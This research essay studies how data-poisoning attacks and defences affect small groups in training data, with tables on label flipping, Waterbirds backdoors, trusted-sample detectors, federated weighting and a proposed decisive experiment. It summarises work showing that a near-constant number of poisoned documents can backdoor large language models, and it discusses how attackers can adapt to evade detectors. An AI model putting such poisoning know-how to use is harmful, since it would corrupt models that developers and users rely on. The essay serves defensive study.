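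Existing defences were unreliable against these attacks. For one subpopulation in a set of face photographs, TRIM, which drops high-loss samples, eliminated a 48-point fall in accuracy. For another, it increased the fall from 24 points to 26. A defence that looks for separate clusters in the network's representations found every poison in one test, but it also removed so much genuine data that the training set shrank by 25.7%. The fall in the targeted group's accuracy only shrank from 22.2 points to 18.8.

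Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, asked whether larger models are easier to attack in this way. They expected this because larger models memorise more, which should make their predictions for a group depend more on the group's own samples. In 1,626 experiments, they flipped labels within chosen groups and measured how much accuracy on each group fell. The table shows the average fall in accuracy on the CivilComments collection of online comments when they flipped two thirds of a group's labels. BERT Tiny is the smallest of the four language models and DistilBERT is the largest.

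| Comments in the group | BERT Tiny (points) | BERT Small (points) | BERT Medium (points) | DistilBERT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 12.8 | 8.4 |
| 200 to 5,000 | 27.2 | 51.5 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| More than 5,000 | 83.7 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 82.9 |

Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. In a group of 314 non-toxic comments connected with Buddhism, accuracy fell by 2 points for BERT Tiny and 82 points for BERT Medium.

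In the top row, flipping most of the small groups' labels did little harm, so the model can't have been relying much on those labels in its predictions for those groups. The small groups were safe for the reason the counting argument describes. Relying so little on their labels does them no harm if the model can learn the right answers from other comments, but it serves them badly if their labels carry information found nowhere else.

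The comparison between small and large groups also mixes the effect of group size with the effect of attack size. Flipping two thirds of the labels means 67 changes in a group of 100 and 6,700 in a group of 10,000. The differences between models within a row don't have this problem. Gupta and colleagues leave a direct test of their explanation to future work, which would measure whether the groups that are easy to poison are also the ones whose samples the model has memorised.

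### Counts and shares in language models

Most of these arguments concern the number of samples, while researchers usually describe attacks as a share of the data. This difference matters for large language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of poisoned documents needed to install a backdoor stayed nearly constant across these sizes. The same was true when they poisoned the later fine-tuning stage instead.

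This makes attacks on large models easier than researchers had assumed, because the attacker needs an ever smaller share of the data. But the result is partly encouraging for small groups. If a dialect supplies a fixed share of the documents, a dataset 43 times as large contains about 43 times as many documents in that dialect. For the same number of poisons, the ratio of the attacker's share to the group's, α/P₀, falls by a factor of 43, so a defence would need to discount a much smaller fraction of the dialect's documents.

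A defence that removes a fixed percentage of the data doesn't get this benefit. If it discards the most suspicious 1%, it throws out about 43 times as many documents from the largest dataset as from the smallest to catch about the same number of poisons. If rare dialects look suspicious, they would lose the same share of their documents in the largest dataset as in the smallest, even though poisons make up a smaller share of the data.

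Some conflict remains even with larger datasets. They also include even rarer groups, some with only a handful of documents, and an attacker who can add a few hundred documents may be able to add many more. Souly and colleagues studied backdoors in undefended models and didn't measure how any defence would affect rare groups.

### When honest participants differ

In federated learning, the server has to decide how much to trust each participant, and one participant may hold all the data from a small community. Suppose ten participants each report the value they want for one model parameter. Eight report 0 and two report d. If everyone is honest, the average is 0.2d. If the two who differ are attackers, the honest average is 0. The server receives the same ten reports in both cases, so any value it chooses will differ from the honest average by at least 0.1d in one of them.

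With n participants, up to f attackers and a difference of d between honest participants, the same reasoning gives an unavoidable error of at least fd/(2n). If honest participants' data are nearly alike, the server can discard a few outliers while adding little error. If their data are very different, it must risk either admitting attackers or excluding genuine minorities. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues proved more general error bounds that grow with these differences in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023). El-Mhamdi and colleagues had already raised similar concerns about large models trained on data from many different people in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022).

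The median and the trimmed mean both give 0 in this example. That is the right answer if the two participants are attackers, but it ignores them completely if they are honest. This fits the large losses in worst-group accuracy that Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured under both rules.

A server can instead limit each participant's influence without removing it, as *Fairis* does. If participant k reports an unfairness of F_k, on a scale from 0 to 1, its weight is

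weight of k = (η − F_k) / Σ_j (η − F_j)

where the sum runs over all participants and η is a setting slightly above 1. Nobody's weight can reach zero, because η is always larger than F_k. With η = 1.01, three participants with scores of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.22 would get weights of about 9%, 45% and 45%. If the server also limits the size of every update to C, the first participant can move the shared model by at most 0.09C in a round.

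On Taiwanese credit records, the method cut an attacker's weight by 41% to 54% compared with a control that ignored how much data each participant had. In this test, the attacker's accuracy had to stay within four points of an honest participant's. A competing method sometimes cut the attacker's weight further, but on the same data it also gave one participant no weight.

Every participant, including an attacker, keeps some influence under *Fairis*. The counting argument doesn't apply, because the method guarantees only that the attacker's effect will be small, and several small effects can still change a prediction. *Fairis* reduces participants' weight according to how unfair their models are, so one with unusual data but a fair model keeps its full weight. But an honest participant whose local data lead to an unfair model loses influence just as an attacker would.

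Another way out is to stop requiring one model for everybody. In *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021), the participants train a shared model w, and each also trains a personal model v on its own data:

minimise over v: (loss on the participant's own data) + (λ/2) × ‖v − w‖²

The second term penalises a personal model for moving away from the shared one. A large λ keeps the two close, while a small λ lets the participant rely mostly on its own data. The server can therefore use a strict rule such as the median for the shared model, and participants with unusual data can correct the result in their personal models.

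Personal models avoid the dilemma because participants have no reason to suspect their own records, while the server doesn't know that any source of data is honest. They help less if a participant has too little data to correct the shared model, or if a group is spread so thinly that each participant has only one or two of its samples. They don't help a new user who has no data and must rely on the shared model.

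### Guarantees stricter than a defence needs

The counting argument applies to one input at a time, so its effect on a group depends on which inputs need the defence's guarantee. In the Waterbirds backdoor, the attacker wants the model to call a landbird with a white square a waterbird. To stop this, a developer must ensure that no set of 47 training images can change the predictions for landbirds with white squares. Those predictions would then hardly depend on the images of waterbirds on land. This does no harm to the waterbirds on land, because the predictions for them could still depend on all 56 of their images.

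A voting defence can't make this distinction well, because it uses the same number of parts for every input. If it has enough parts to protect the landbirds, most of its classifiers will have seen no waterbirds on land, but their votes will count as much as the others' when the input is one of those birds. This is a weakness of voting, and the counting argument doesn't rule out another defence that is strict about common images and lets rare ones depend on a few samples. Such a defence would need a way to recognise rare inputs, though, and an attacker might try to make the trigger look like a rare feature.

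Guarantees of this kind are demanding in other ways too. Levine and Feizi's figures assume the attacker can choose a different set of poisons for every test image, whereas a real attacker must choose one set before training and use it for every target. The guarantees also cover every possible set of samples, including many that no attacker would have a reason to add. They require that the prediction never changes, although a developer might accept a small increase in the probability of a mistake. A defence that relaxed any of these conditions could leave a small group with more influence.

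None of this helps when the attacker targets the small group itself. The predictions that need protection are then the ones that may depend on the group's few samples. If a defence guaranteed that those predictions would stay the same under as many changes to the training data as the group has samples, the group's samples could not influence them. Correct predictions would then have to come from similar cases elsewhere in the data or from records that the developer has a separate reason to trust.

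## What group labels, trusted samples and known sources change

Outside information about a training set can help a learner find a model, but it can't change which models exist. So if a few verified records or a column of group labels lead a learner to a model that does well on both goals, the goals themselves were not in conflict. The third factual question on which the views disagree is therefore how much outside information a learner needs, and whether a developer can get it.

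### A clean validation set as a reference

Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FR-Train*, designed a method that pursues fairness and resistance to poisoning in a single training run. It trains a classifier alongside two auxiliary models called discriminators:

1. The classifier predicts a label for each training record.
2. The fairness discriminator tries to guess a person's group from the prediction alone. If it can't do better than chance, both groups are getting positive predictions at the same rate.
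3. The robustness discriminator sees training records with the classifier's predictions, mixed with records from a clean validation set with their true labels. It tries to tell the two sources apart, which is easier if poisoning has distorted the predictions.
4. The classifier learns to fit the training labels while making both discriminators fail.
5. The robustness discriminator's output also sets the weight of each training record, so records that look unlike the clean set count for less.

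The classifier minimises

(1 − λ₁ − λ₂) × L₁ + λ₁ × L₂ + λ₂ × L₃

where L₁ is its ordinary loss, L₂ and L₃ measure how well the two discriminators do, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the emphasis on fairness and robustness. The method needs a group label for every record, and a clean validation set that was 5% to 10% the size of the training set in the main experiments.

The groups are men and women. The attack flipped the labels of 10% of the training data, all within one group, using the flips that would reduce accuracy most. The fairness score in the table is the lower of the two groups' positive prediction rates divided by the higher, so 1 means equal rates.

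| Method, trained on poisoned data | COMPAS fairness | COMPAS accuracy (%) | Adult fairness | Adult accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.454 | 63.1 | 0.189 | 81.9 |
| Adversarial debiasing (fairness only) | 0.813 | 57.0 | 0.755 | 56.3 |
| Label bias correction (fairness only) | 0.838 | 67.1 | 0.760 | 79.2 |
| FR-Train | 0.846 | 67.0 | 0.847 | 80.9 |

FR-Train lost at most two points of accuracy compared with training on clean data, and its fairness scores didn't fall. But on COMPAS, label bias correction did just as well without trusted data. On Adult, the same fairness method trained only on the validation set reached 79.9% accuracy and a fairness score of 0.795, so the trusted records alone could account for most of the result.

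The fairness score also hides a large gap in error rates between the women and men who earned more than $50,000. The published counts for Adult imply that FR-Train correctly identified 71% of these women but only 37% of these men. About 11% of the women and 32% of the men in the test data earned that much, so a model that makes positive predictions at equal rates for both groups must misclassify some people. Neither group was rare. Women made up about a third of the test records, so the ratio α/P₀ was roughly 0.3, well below the values near 1 in the main Waterbirds and CelebA experiments.

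### Group labels without trusted samples

A year later, *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (Roh, Whang and colleagues, 2021) kept the group labels but dropped the clean validation set. It started from a filter that keeps the samples with the lowest loss, much as TRIM does. On COMPAS, the smallest of the four sets defined by sex and outcome had the highest loss throughout training, so the filter would discard records from that set most often. With 10% of labels flipped, the filter raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.6% but widened the gap between the sexes.

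Their method filters the data using a quota for each group within each class. Before each pass through the data, it sorts the samples by loss and, starting from the lowest, keeps each one unless that would exceed the expected number of clean samples or the group's quota. Training then weights the groups to match their quotas. After the pass, the method slightly raises the quota of whichever group has the higher loss. The developer has to know or estimate the share of clean data, but doesn't need any samples known to be clean.

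The quotas limit how far one group's easy samples can displace another's harder ones. A rare record is compared with others in its own group, so it can be kept even if it looks harder than a common one.

The next table gives results on COMPAS with 10% of labels flipped, either anywhere or within one group. The gap is the largest difference between a group's rate of positive predictions and everyone's, among people with the same true outcome.

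| Method | Accuracy, flips anywhere (%) | Gap (points) | Accuracy, flips in one group (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50.3 | 12.3 | 51.3 | 66.8 |
| Sample selection | 52.1 | 4.4 | 54.5 | 8.4 |
| FR-Train | 62.0 | 7.4 | 61.1 | 8.1 |

Sample selection made the predictions much fairer, but their accuracy, at 52% to 55%, was too low for them to be of much use. With its trusted records, FR-Train was seven to ten points more accurate. On artificial data, sample selection needed only the group labels to match FR-Train on both accuracy and fairness. Running the lowest-loss filter first and a fairness method afterwards worked less well, leaving a fairness gap of 31.5 points on COMPAS when the label flips fell in one group.

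Group labels would have been less useful against the Waterbirds backdoor. The poisoned images had the same label and background as the rarest genuine images, so a developer who recorded every background correctly would still have put them in the "waterbird on land" group. Group DRO would then have amplified them along with the genuine images.

### Comparing suspect data with trusted samples

Other defences use trusted samples to learn what clean data looks like. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, describe a recent one. It first trains a classifier on the suspect data and takes each image's representation h from an inner layer. It then looks for the mixture of trusted images from the same class that comes closest to h:

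minimise over a: ‖h − Σ_j a_j r_j‖² + λ‖a‖², with every a_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j a_j = 1

Here r_j is the representation of trusted image j, and the λ term penalises mixtures that rely on just a few images. Subtracting the best mixture from h leaves a residual, the part of h that the trusted images can't account for. Because a large residual alone isn't enough to flag an image, SCR checks whether many residuals in a class point the same way, as they should if the images share a trigger. If one class stands out strongly from the others, SCR flags the images in it whose residuals go furthest in that direction.

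With 30 trusted images per class, SCR detected 99.7% of poisons on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on CIFAR-100, averaged over the attacks. It wrongly flagged 2.0% and 0.4% of the clean images. SCR flags images only in classes that stand out, and in the paper's worked example only the attacked class did. If that was typical, SCR wrongly flagged about a fifth of the attacked class's genuine images on CIFAR-10 and more than 40% on CIFAR-100. After retraining, accuracy on the attacked class was 2.3 and 3.6 points lower than when the researchers removed exactly the poisons. They don't report which genuine images SCR removed.

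Rare images are the obvious candidates. Detectors of this kind usually come with the assumption, which *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) states outright, that the trusted samples follow the same distribution as the clean training data. On Waterbirds, 5% of the waterbirds are on land. A random set of 30 trusted waterbirds would contain none of these with a probability of 21%, and one or none with a probability of 55%. With none, SCR would have to reconstruct each waterbird on land from birds on water, and the land would be left over every time. That is a shared residual, just as a white square is. (SCR would need some changes before anyone could try this, because it compares each class with the median class and Waterbirds has only two.)

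Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues hypothesise that this worry applies generally. They expect small trusted sets to contain too few minority samples, so defences would keep deleting genuine ones. They suggest that a trusted set balanced across groups might solve the problem, but cite work suggesting that such a set would be hard to collect and keep free of poisons.

No direct test seems to have appeared since. The closest is in *RPP*, which tests the two defences the hypothesis mentions, ASSET and Confusion Training, on uneven classes. When the largest CIFAR-10 class was twice the size of the small ones, ASSET detected 53% of the poisons in a simple backdoor attack and Confusion Training detected 75%. When it was 100 times the size, they detected none, and across ten attacks neither found more than 22%. Imbalance therefore badly damaged these defences, but not in the predicted way, since they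 missed poisons and in most cases flagged fewer clean images than before. The published rates aren't broken down by class, and the experiments don't cover rare groups within a class.

RPP's own detector adds random noise to an image and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. They should change little for poisoned images, so the detector flags an image if its probabilities change less than those of about 95% of the images in a trusted set. With 100 trusted images, a theorem limits the expected share of clean images flagged to about 6%. This limit is an average over all clean data, so a detector could flag every member of a group that makes up 5% of the data and still stay within it. The paper warns that an unrepresentative trusted set could lead to more false alarms for under-represented groups.

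### How many trusted samples a small group needs

SCR's detection rate improved little beyond about 30 trusted images per class. Nobody has tested whether a rare group needs as many. If it does, a developer would have to check about 2,600 random Waterbirds images to find 30 waterbirds on land, but could collect just 30 by looking for that group specifically.

Settling one specific doubt can take even fewer. In the earlier example, a lender couldn't tell a small community's true loan records from copies with the outcomes reversed. Suppose 90% of the community really had the same outcome. If the lender phones five randomly chosen borrowers and asks what happened to their loans, the majority answer will match the community's usual outcome 99% of the time, however large the file is. The calls remove the ambiguity that made the attack impossible to resist, though they don't identify which individuals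 are the exceptions.

A validation set of 5% was enough for FR-Train on artificial data. A set of 0.1%, or about two records, did more harm than good until Roh, Lee and colleagues reduced the weight on the robustness discriminator.

### Wrong and forged group labels

Group labels are often wrong. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, point out that people may conceal their group in surveys because they fear discrimination, and that datasets of faked videos often use another model's guesses as demographic labels. They flipped up to half of the group labels in the Adult dataset and in a set of such videos, then trained existing fairness methods on the result. As they flipped more labels, the groups differed significantly more in how often the model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one.

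They also prove that a model that meets their fairness condition for the recorded groups can violate it for the true groups by at most γ. Here γ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the data in the recorded groups and in the true ones, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. As a remedy, they require fairness for every set of groups within that bound.

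For small groups, γ can be too large to help. Suppose a population has two groups and 10% of group labels are flipped at random. If the groups are equal in size, 10% of the people recorded in each belong to the other. If the smaller group makes up 10% of the population, half of the people recorded in it belong to the larger group. If it makes up 1%, that share rises to 92%.

Accurate labels for the wrong groups can also do harm. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained 306 models for *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* using different group definitions, some of which gave worse results than ordinary training. They based their setting on a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex hadn't helped because the model relied on chest drains and ECG wires, which were unevenly spread between men and women.

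These studies concern mistakes, and deliberate forgery is worse. In the copying attack, every forged record is labelled as belonging to the small community. Group labels that arrive with the suspect data therefore don't help against the attack, and a method that uses them to protect the community would also protect the forgeries. Labels can help against such an attacker only if they come from a source the attacker can't write to.

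### Human review, known sources and their price

The usual objection to using outside information is that it is expensive, intrusive and itself open to attack. One estimate of the expense comes from FR-Train, for which Roh, Lee and colleagues built validation sets by paying online workers 3 cents an answer. They averaged up to 11 answers per record, so each record cost up to 33 cents.

Under the backdoor attack on Waterbirds, Just Train Twice picked out about 400 images to amplify, including nearly all the poisons. At the same rate, having people check those images would cost roughly $130. If they removed every landbird labelled "waterbird", the result would be almost exactly the "ideal" oracle run, which did well on both goals. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would not help against clean-label attacks such as Gradient Matching.

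There is less evidence on data provenance, the record of where each sample came from. In federated learning, the server knows which participant sent each update, and FairMean worked fairly well by limiting each participant's influence. For data that a developer collects centrally, no study seems to have measured whether knowing the sources lets a defence spare rare groups. Knowing the sources should help when the attacker uses a few accounts and the group's samples come from many, but it could harm a community whose data all comes from one source.

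The loss of privacy is harder to quantify. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues give privacy as one reason why group labels are often missing, and a developer who needs them for every training record must collect many more than one who needs them only for a small validation set. Just Train Twice worked with 119 labelled images, in a test with no attacker.

Two results for FR-Train on COMPAS give some idea of how much damage an attack on the trusted data can do. The online workers had to guess from a defendant's record whether the defendant would reoffend, and they were about as accurate as a logistic regression that was right 66% of the time. Roughly a third of the "clean" validation labels were therefore wrong, yet FR-Train's accuracy was 67.0% with them and 67.4% with the true outcomes. In later experiments, Roh, Whang and colleagues gave FR-Train a validation set in which the attack had flipped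 only 10% of the labels, as it had in the training set, and accuracy fell from 62.0% to 50.2%.

The two studies had sharply different results, though they also used different attacks and fairness measures. A likely reason is that the workers judged from the same facts as the classifier, so their mistakes resembled those of a good classifier, while the attacker chose which labels to flip in order to do damage. A developer with a limited budget may do better to spend it keeping attackers away from the trusted set than making every label in it correct.

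## Tests that would tell a conflict of goals from a conflict of methods

Most of the experiments described so far measured one method or one attack, so their results often fit more than one kind of conflict. But the three kinds imply different predictions, which researchers could test by measuring the trade-off, meaning how much worst-group accuracy a developer has to give up to reduce attack success by a given amount.

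| Test | Conflict of objectives | Conflict of information | Conflict of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the method which samples are poisoned | Trade-off remains | Trade-off disappears | Trade-off disappears |
| Replace the difficulty measure with an unrelated signal, and keep the attack the same | Trade-off remains | Trade-off may shrink, because the attacker didn't expect the signal | Trade-off shrinks if the signal is a good one |
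| Let the attacker adapt to the new signal | Trade-off remains | Trade-off returns | Trade-off stays smaller |
| Raise α/P₀ | Same trade-off at every ratio, even with no poisons | Slight at low ratios, severe near 1 | Can be severe at low ratios, and differs between methods |
| Enlarge the dataset, with α/P₀ fixed | Trade-off remains | Trade-off levels off above zero | Trade-off can shrink to nothing with the right method |
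| Add outside information | Trade-off remains | Shrinks sharply if the information concerns the rare group | May shrink, but a better method does as well without it |

The most direct test for a conflict of goals is an oracle run, in which the method is given a list of exactly which samples are poisoned. If the trade-off remains, missing information can't be the cause. The method could still be a poor one, so researchers should also train a model on the original clean data for comparison. With a clean-label attack, the oracle should restore the original pictures instead of deleting the altered ones. Gradient Matching altered most of the waterbirds on land, so deleting the altered pictures would harm that group even if the two goals were compatible.

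Testing a defence that uses a new signal proves little unless the attacker can adapt to it. Suppose a defence ignores loss and looks for a small patch shared by many images in one class. It would catch the white squares and spare the waterbirds on land, but an attacker who knew about it could spread the trigger faintly over the whole image. If attackers can restore the old trade-off for every signal researchers try, the data probably don't contain enough information to separate poisoned examples from rare ones. If evading the signal makes the attack much weaker, better methods can resolve at least part of the conflict.

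Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues have already done part of the ratio test. They increased the share of backdoor poisons in Waterbirds from 0.4% to 2%, raising α/P₀ from about 0.3 to 1.7. In the oracle runs, worst-group accuracy stayed between 81% and 83% and attack success never exceeded 0.6%. Without the oracle, Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy fell from 78.6% to 62.0%. The flat oracle results are expected if the objectives are compatible, but the fall fits both of the other explanations.

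The corresponding test of EPIc hints at a fault in the method. Deleting images from under-represented groups lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.6 points with 0.5% of the data poisoned, 3.2 points with 1%, and 0.3 points with 2%. If missing information were the cause, the drop should have grown with the ratio of poisons to group images. However, the standard deviations were as high as six points, so the trend could be chance. The team also never changed the size of the group, so these tests can't separate the effect of the ratio from that of the number of poisons.

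In the CelebA tests, the harm from EPIc's deletions, measured as the accuracy gap between the oracle runs and standard EPIc, shrank as the dataset grew with the ratio fixed. But about three quarters of that change came from the oracle runs getting worse, while standard EPIc improved by only about three points. The shrinking gap is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears for the idea that more data would solve the problem. Researchers should report both accuracies as well as the gap.

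The most useful test of outside information is to compare verified samples from the rare group with the same number of verified samples chosen at random. If the problem is missing information about the group, the samples from that group should help much more. Researchers also need to count the group information they already use. For example, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels.

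### Why one failure or one success settles little

If a conflict of information is unavoidable, then whichever learner the developer picks, some attack will defeat it. The combination of EPIc and Just Train Twice was only one learner, tested at three stopping points.

Even when a whole family of methods fails, the goal may still be achievable. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) describes an example from the theory of evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a finished model. Earlier researchers had constructed a problem in which no learner that returns a single classifier from a fixed list can learn to withstand such attacks, but learners that combine several classifiers can. Hanneke and Shaeiri's own method trains classifiers on random subsets of the data and combines their predictions.

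Success against a fixed attack is just as limited, because a developer needs one learner that withstands every attack the attacker could carry out. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a series of papers in which stronger or adaptive attacks broke evasion defences that had once looked effective.

Proofs can show more than experiments here. If two situations produce the same training data, as in the copying attack, no learner can tell them apart. In the other direction, a voting defence is guaranteed to work against every attack up to a certain size. In the many realistic cases between these extremes, the variety of the tests matters more than their number. If methods using ten unrelated signals all failed, that would be much better evidence of a structural conflict than the failure of ten methods using variations on loss.

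### A precedent: accuracy and altered test inputs

Researchers have had a similar dispute about evasion attacks. The usual defence is adversarial training, which alters each training input to fool the current model and then trains on the altered version. This tends to make models less accurate on ordinary inputs, and researchers disagreed about whether that loss of accuracy is inevitable. (In the titles of the papers below, "robustness" means resistance to evasion attacks, not to poisoning.)

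Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy is inevitable for an invented population. Every example has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature, also +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each made up of a small shift in the direction of the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features and a shift of 0.03, their average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can make the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label.

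Consider a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, and the classifier can afford to get at most a fifth of those wrong, so when the features disagree it must usually follow the weak ones. After an attack, most inputs have a correct strong feature and misleading weak ones. The classifier cannot tell these inputs from ordinary ones in which the strong feature is wrong, so it usually follows the weak features and makes a mistake. If p is the probability that the strong feature is right, the theorem states that

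accuracy under attack ≤ p/(1 − p) × error rate on ordinary inputs

With p = 0.95 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. More training data can't remove the trade-off, because it comes from the limited information in each input. This is a conflict of goals, as with the mail filter that is given only subject lines.

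In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) asked whether real images resemble this population. They measured how close images from different classes come to one another. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual limit on the attacker's changes | Smallest distance between classes in the training set |
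|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that withstands any change smaller than r. It assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. A picture of a cat altered by less than r is still within r of the cats, and therefore more than r from every other class. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times the change attackers are usually allowed. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues concluded that the trade-off on such images results from current training methods. They acknowledge that the theorem concerns all possible images, while they measured only those in the datasets.

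The theorem also doesn't show how to find such a classifier. The team tried adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, to three protective methods. With one of them, TRADES, accuracy on ordinary SVHN images rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, and accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10 the gains were only about one and two points, and ordinary accuracy was still seven points below that of a model trained without protection.

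### What later work found

A third explanation, lack of data, emerged at about the same time. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that correctly labelled extra examples can make a model worse even when a perfect model exists. Suppose an outcome always equals x₁, and a second feature, x₂, is irrelevant. A learner that has seen neither feature vary chooses the smallest coefficients that fit its data, which are 0 and 0. It then receives one extra example, in which x₁, x₂ and the outcome are all 1. The smallest coefficients that fit are now ½ and ½. If both features have an average of zero and vary independently, the mean squared error changes from

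Var(x₁) to ¼ Var(x₁) + ¼ Var(x₂)

which is an increase whenever x₂ has more than three times the variance of x₁. Adversarial training adds examples of this kind, and with enough data the problem goes away. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the accuracy cost of adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. A method that also used unlabelled images improved accuracy both with and without an attack, compared with adversarial training alone.

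By contrast, Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set and found that adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy when there was little data, most clearly on MNIST. It reduced accuracy only as they added more. A test that enlarges the dataset therefore has to cover a wide range of sizes, because results from a narrow range could support either side.

Learning a classifier that withstands attack can take an enormous amount of data. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed problems in which the label is revealed by one tiny feature that an attacker can erase. The other features also determine the label, but through an arbitrary rule with at least 64 times as many cases as the learner has samples. Ordinary classification is trivial and a classifier that withstands the attack exists, yet any learner's accuracy under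 attack is below 51% on average. This resembles a conflict of information, although it comes from scarce data rather than corrupted data. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised the guaranteed accuracy under attack by about five percentage points.

Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that learning to withstand altered inputs needs no more samples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result because their theorem compares the two tasks for the same set of candidate classifiers, under the least favourable population. If that set contains every possible rule, learning is hard even without an attacker. Their guarantee is also relative to the best accuracy any candidate achieves under attack, so it does not remove the trade-off described by Tsipras and colleagues.

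Part of the remaining gap comes from how researchers define the goal. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% with larger models and datasets. In a small test, people's accuracy was also near 90%, because about a tenth of the altered pictures no longer fitted their original labels. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues could not have detected this from the distances they measured, because two classes can be far apart in a dataset while some of the pictures between them are ambiguous.

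In practice, protected models still have lower ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 protected models, published between 2018 and 2024, with unprotected ones. On four benchmarks, the average gap between models of the same or similar design was 3.5 to 17.5 points. Training methods seem to account for some of this gap. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that making smaller changes to training images near the boundary between classes improved ordinary accuracy and hardly affected accuracy under attack.

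The theorem that started the dispute was correct, but it didn't describe the image benchmarks well. The reply showed that a good classifier could exist, as the oracle runs do for poisoning, but that did not make one easy to learn.

### Where the comparison fails

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the distances between classes in standard, unpoisoned datasets and still had to set aside a few images, including an SVHN picture that appeared twice with different labels. An attacker can create such pairs by copying a group's images with the opposite labels, which reduces the measured distance between classes to zero. The true classes may be as far apart as before, but the developer can't measure that from the corrupted data.

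Extra data helps less against poisoning than against evasion, because an attacker who controls a fixed share of the training data adds more poisoned examples as the dataset grows. In the evasion dispute, the training data are clean, so collecting more can reduce the trade-off.

The evasion studies also measured average accuracy, which Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues acknowledge can hide failures on rare classes. A classifier could be both accurate and robust on average and still fail a small group.

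### What a decisive experiment would need

Waterbirds is a good starting point because its pictures are composites, so researchers can choose how many waterbirds to put on land. They could use groups of 50, 100 and 200, and add poisons equal to 10%, 30% and 100% of each group. Each ratio would then occur with three different numbers of poisons, which would show whether the ratio or the count matters more. At least part of the experiment should be repeated on a much larger dataset.

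Researchers should test each method against three attacks. The first is the white-square backdoor, for comparison with earlier work. The second is a backdoor by an attacker who knows the method and can train against it repeatedly, with as much computing time as the developer had for tuning the defence. The third, as a check, is the copying attack. If a method defeats it, the correct labels must have been recoverable from other data, such as the waterbirds on water, and the researchers should repeat the test on a group whose labels can't be inferred from the rest of the data.

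Single results are hard to compare. A method with 77% worst-group accuracy and 15% attack success is neither better nor worse than one with 73% and 7%. Researchers should run each method at about ten settings, from lenient to strict, and plot its trade-off curve beside the curve from an oracle run. Such a curve would have shown where worst-group accuracy collapsed in the attempt to combine EPIc with Just Train Twice.

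The controls should include running every method on unpoisoned data and training a model with neither a defence nor a group method. Bunzel argues that evasion studies rarely report the unprotected baseline, which hides how much protection reduces performance. The EPIc experiments also lacked this baseline.

Three runs per setting are too few. If worst-group accuracy has a standard deviation of five points, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about four points with three runs each, and 1.6 with twenty. An attack that works in one training run out of ten has a 73% chance of failing in all three runs, and a 12% chance of failing in all twenty. Researchers should also publish the result of every run, because averages are a poor summary of attacks that either work almost completely or fail.

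Three group sizes, three ratios and three attacks, plus an unpoisoned control for each group size, make 30 combinations. Testing each combination at ten settings, with twenty runs per setting, would take 6,000 training runs per method, plus any the adaptive attacker needs. That is a lot of computing, but Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each attack in their study of backdoors.

Suppose, against the adaptive attacker, the best method's curve came close to the oracle's when poisons equalled 10% of the group, but no method's curve did when they equalled 100%. Other methods' losses at 10% would then be due to flaws in those methods. At 100%, missing information would be the more likely explanation, and researchers could test this by adding a few verified pictures of waterbirds on land.
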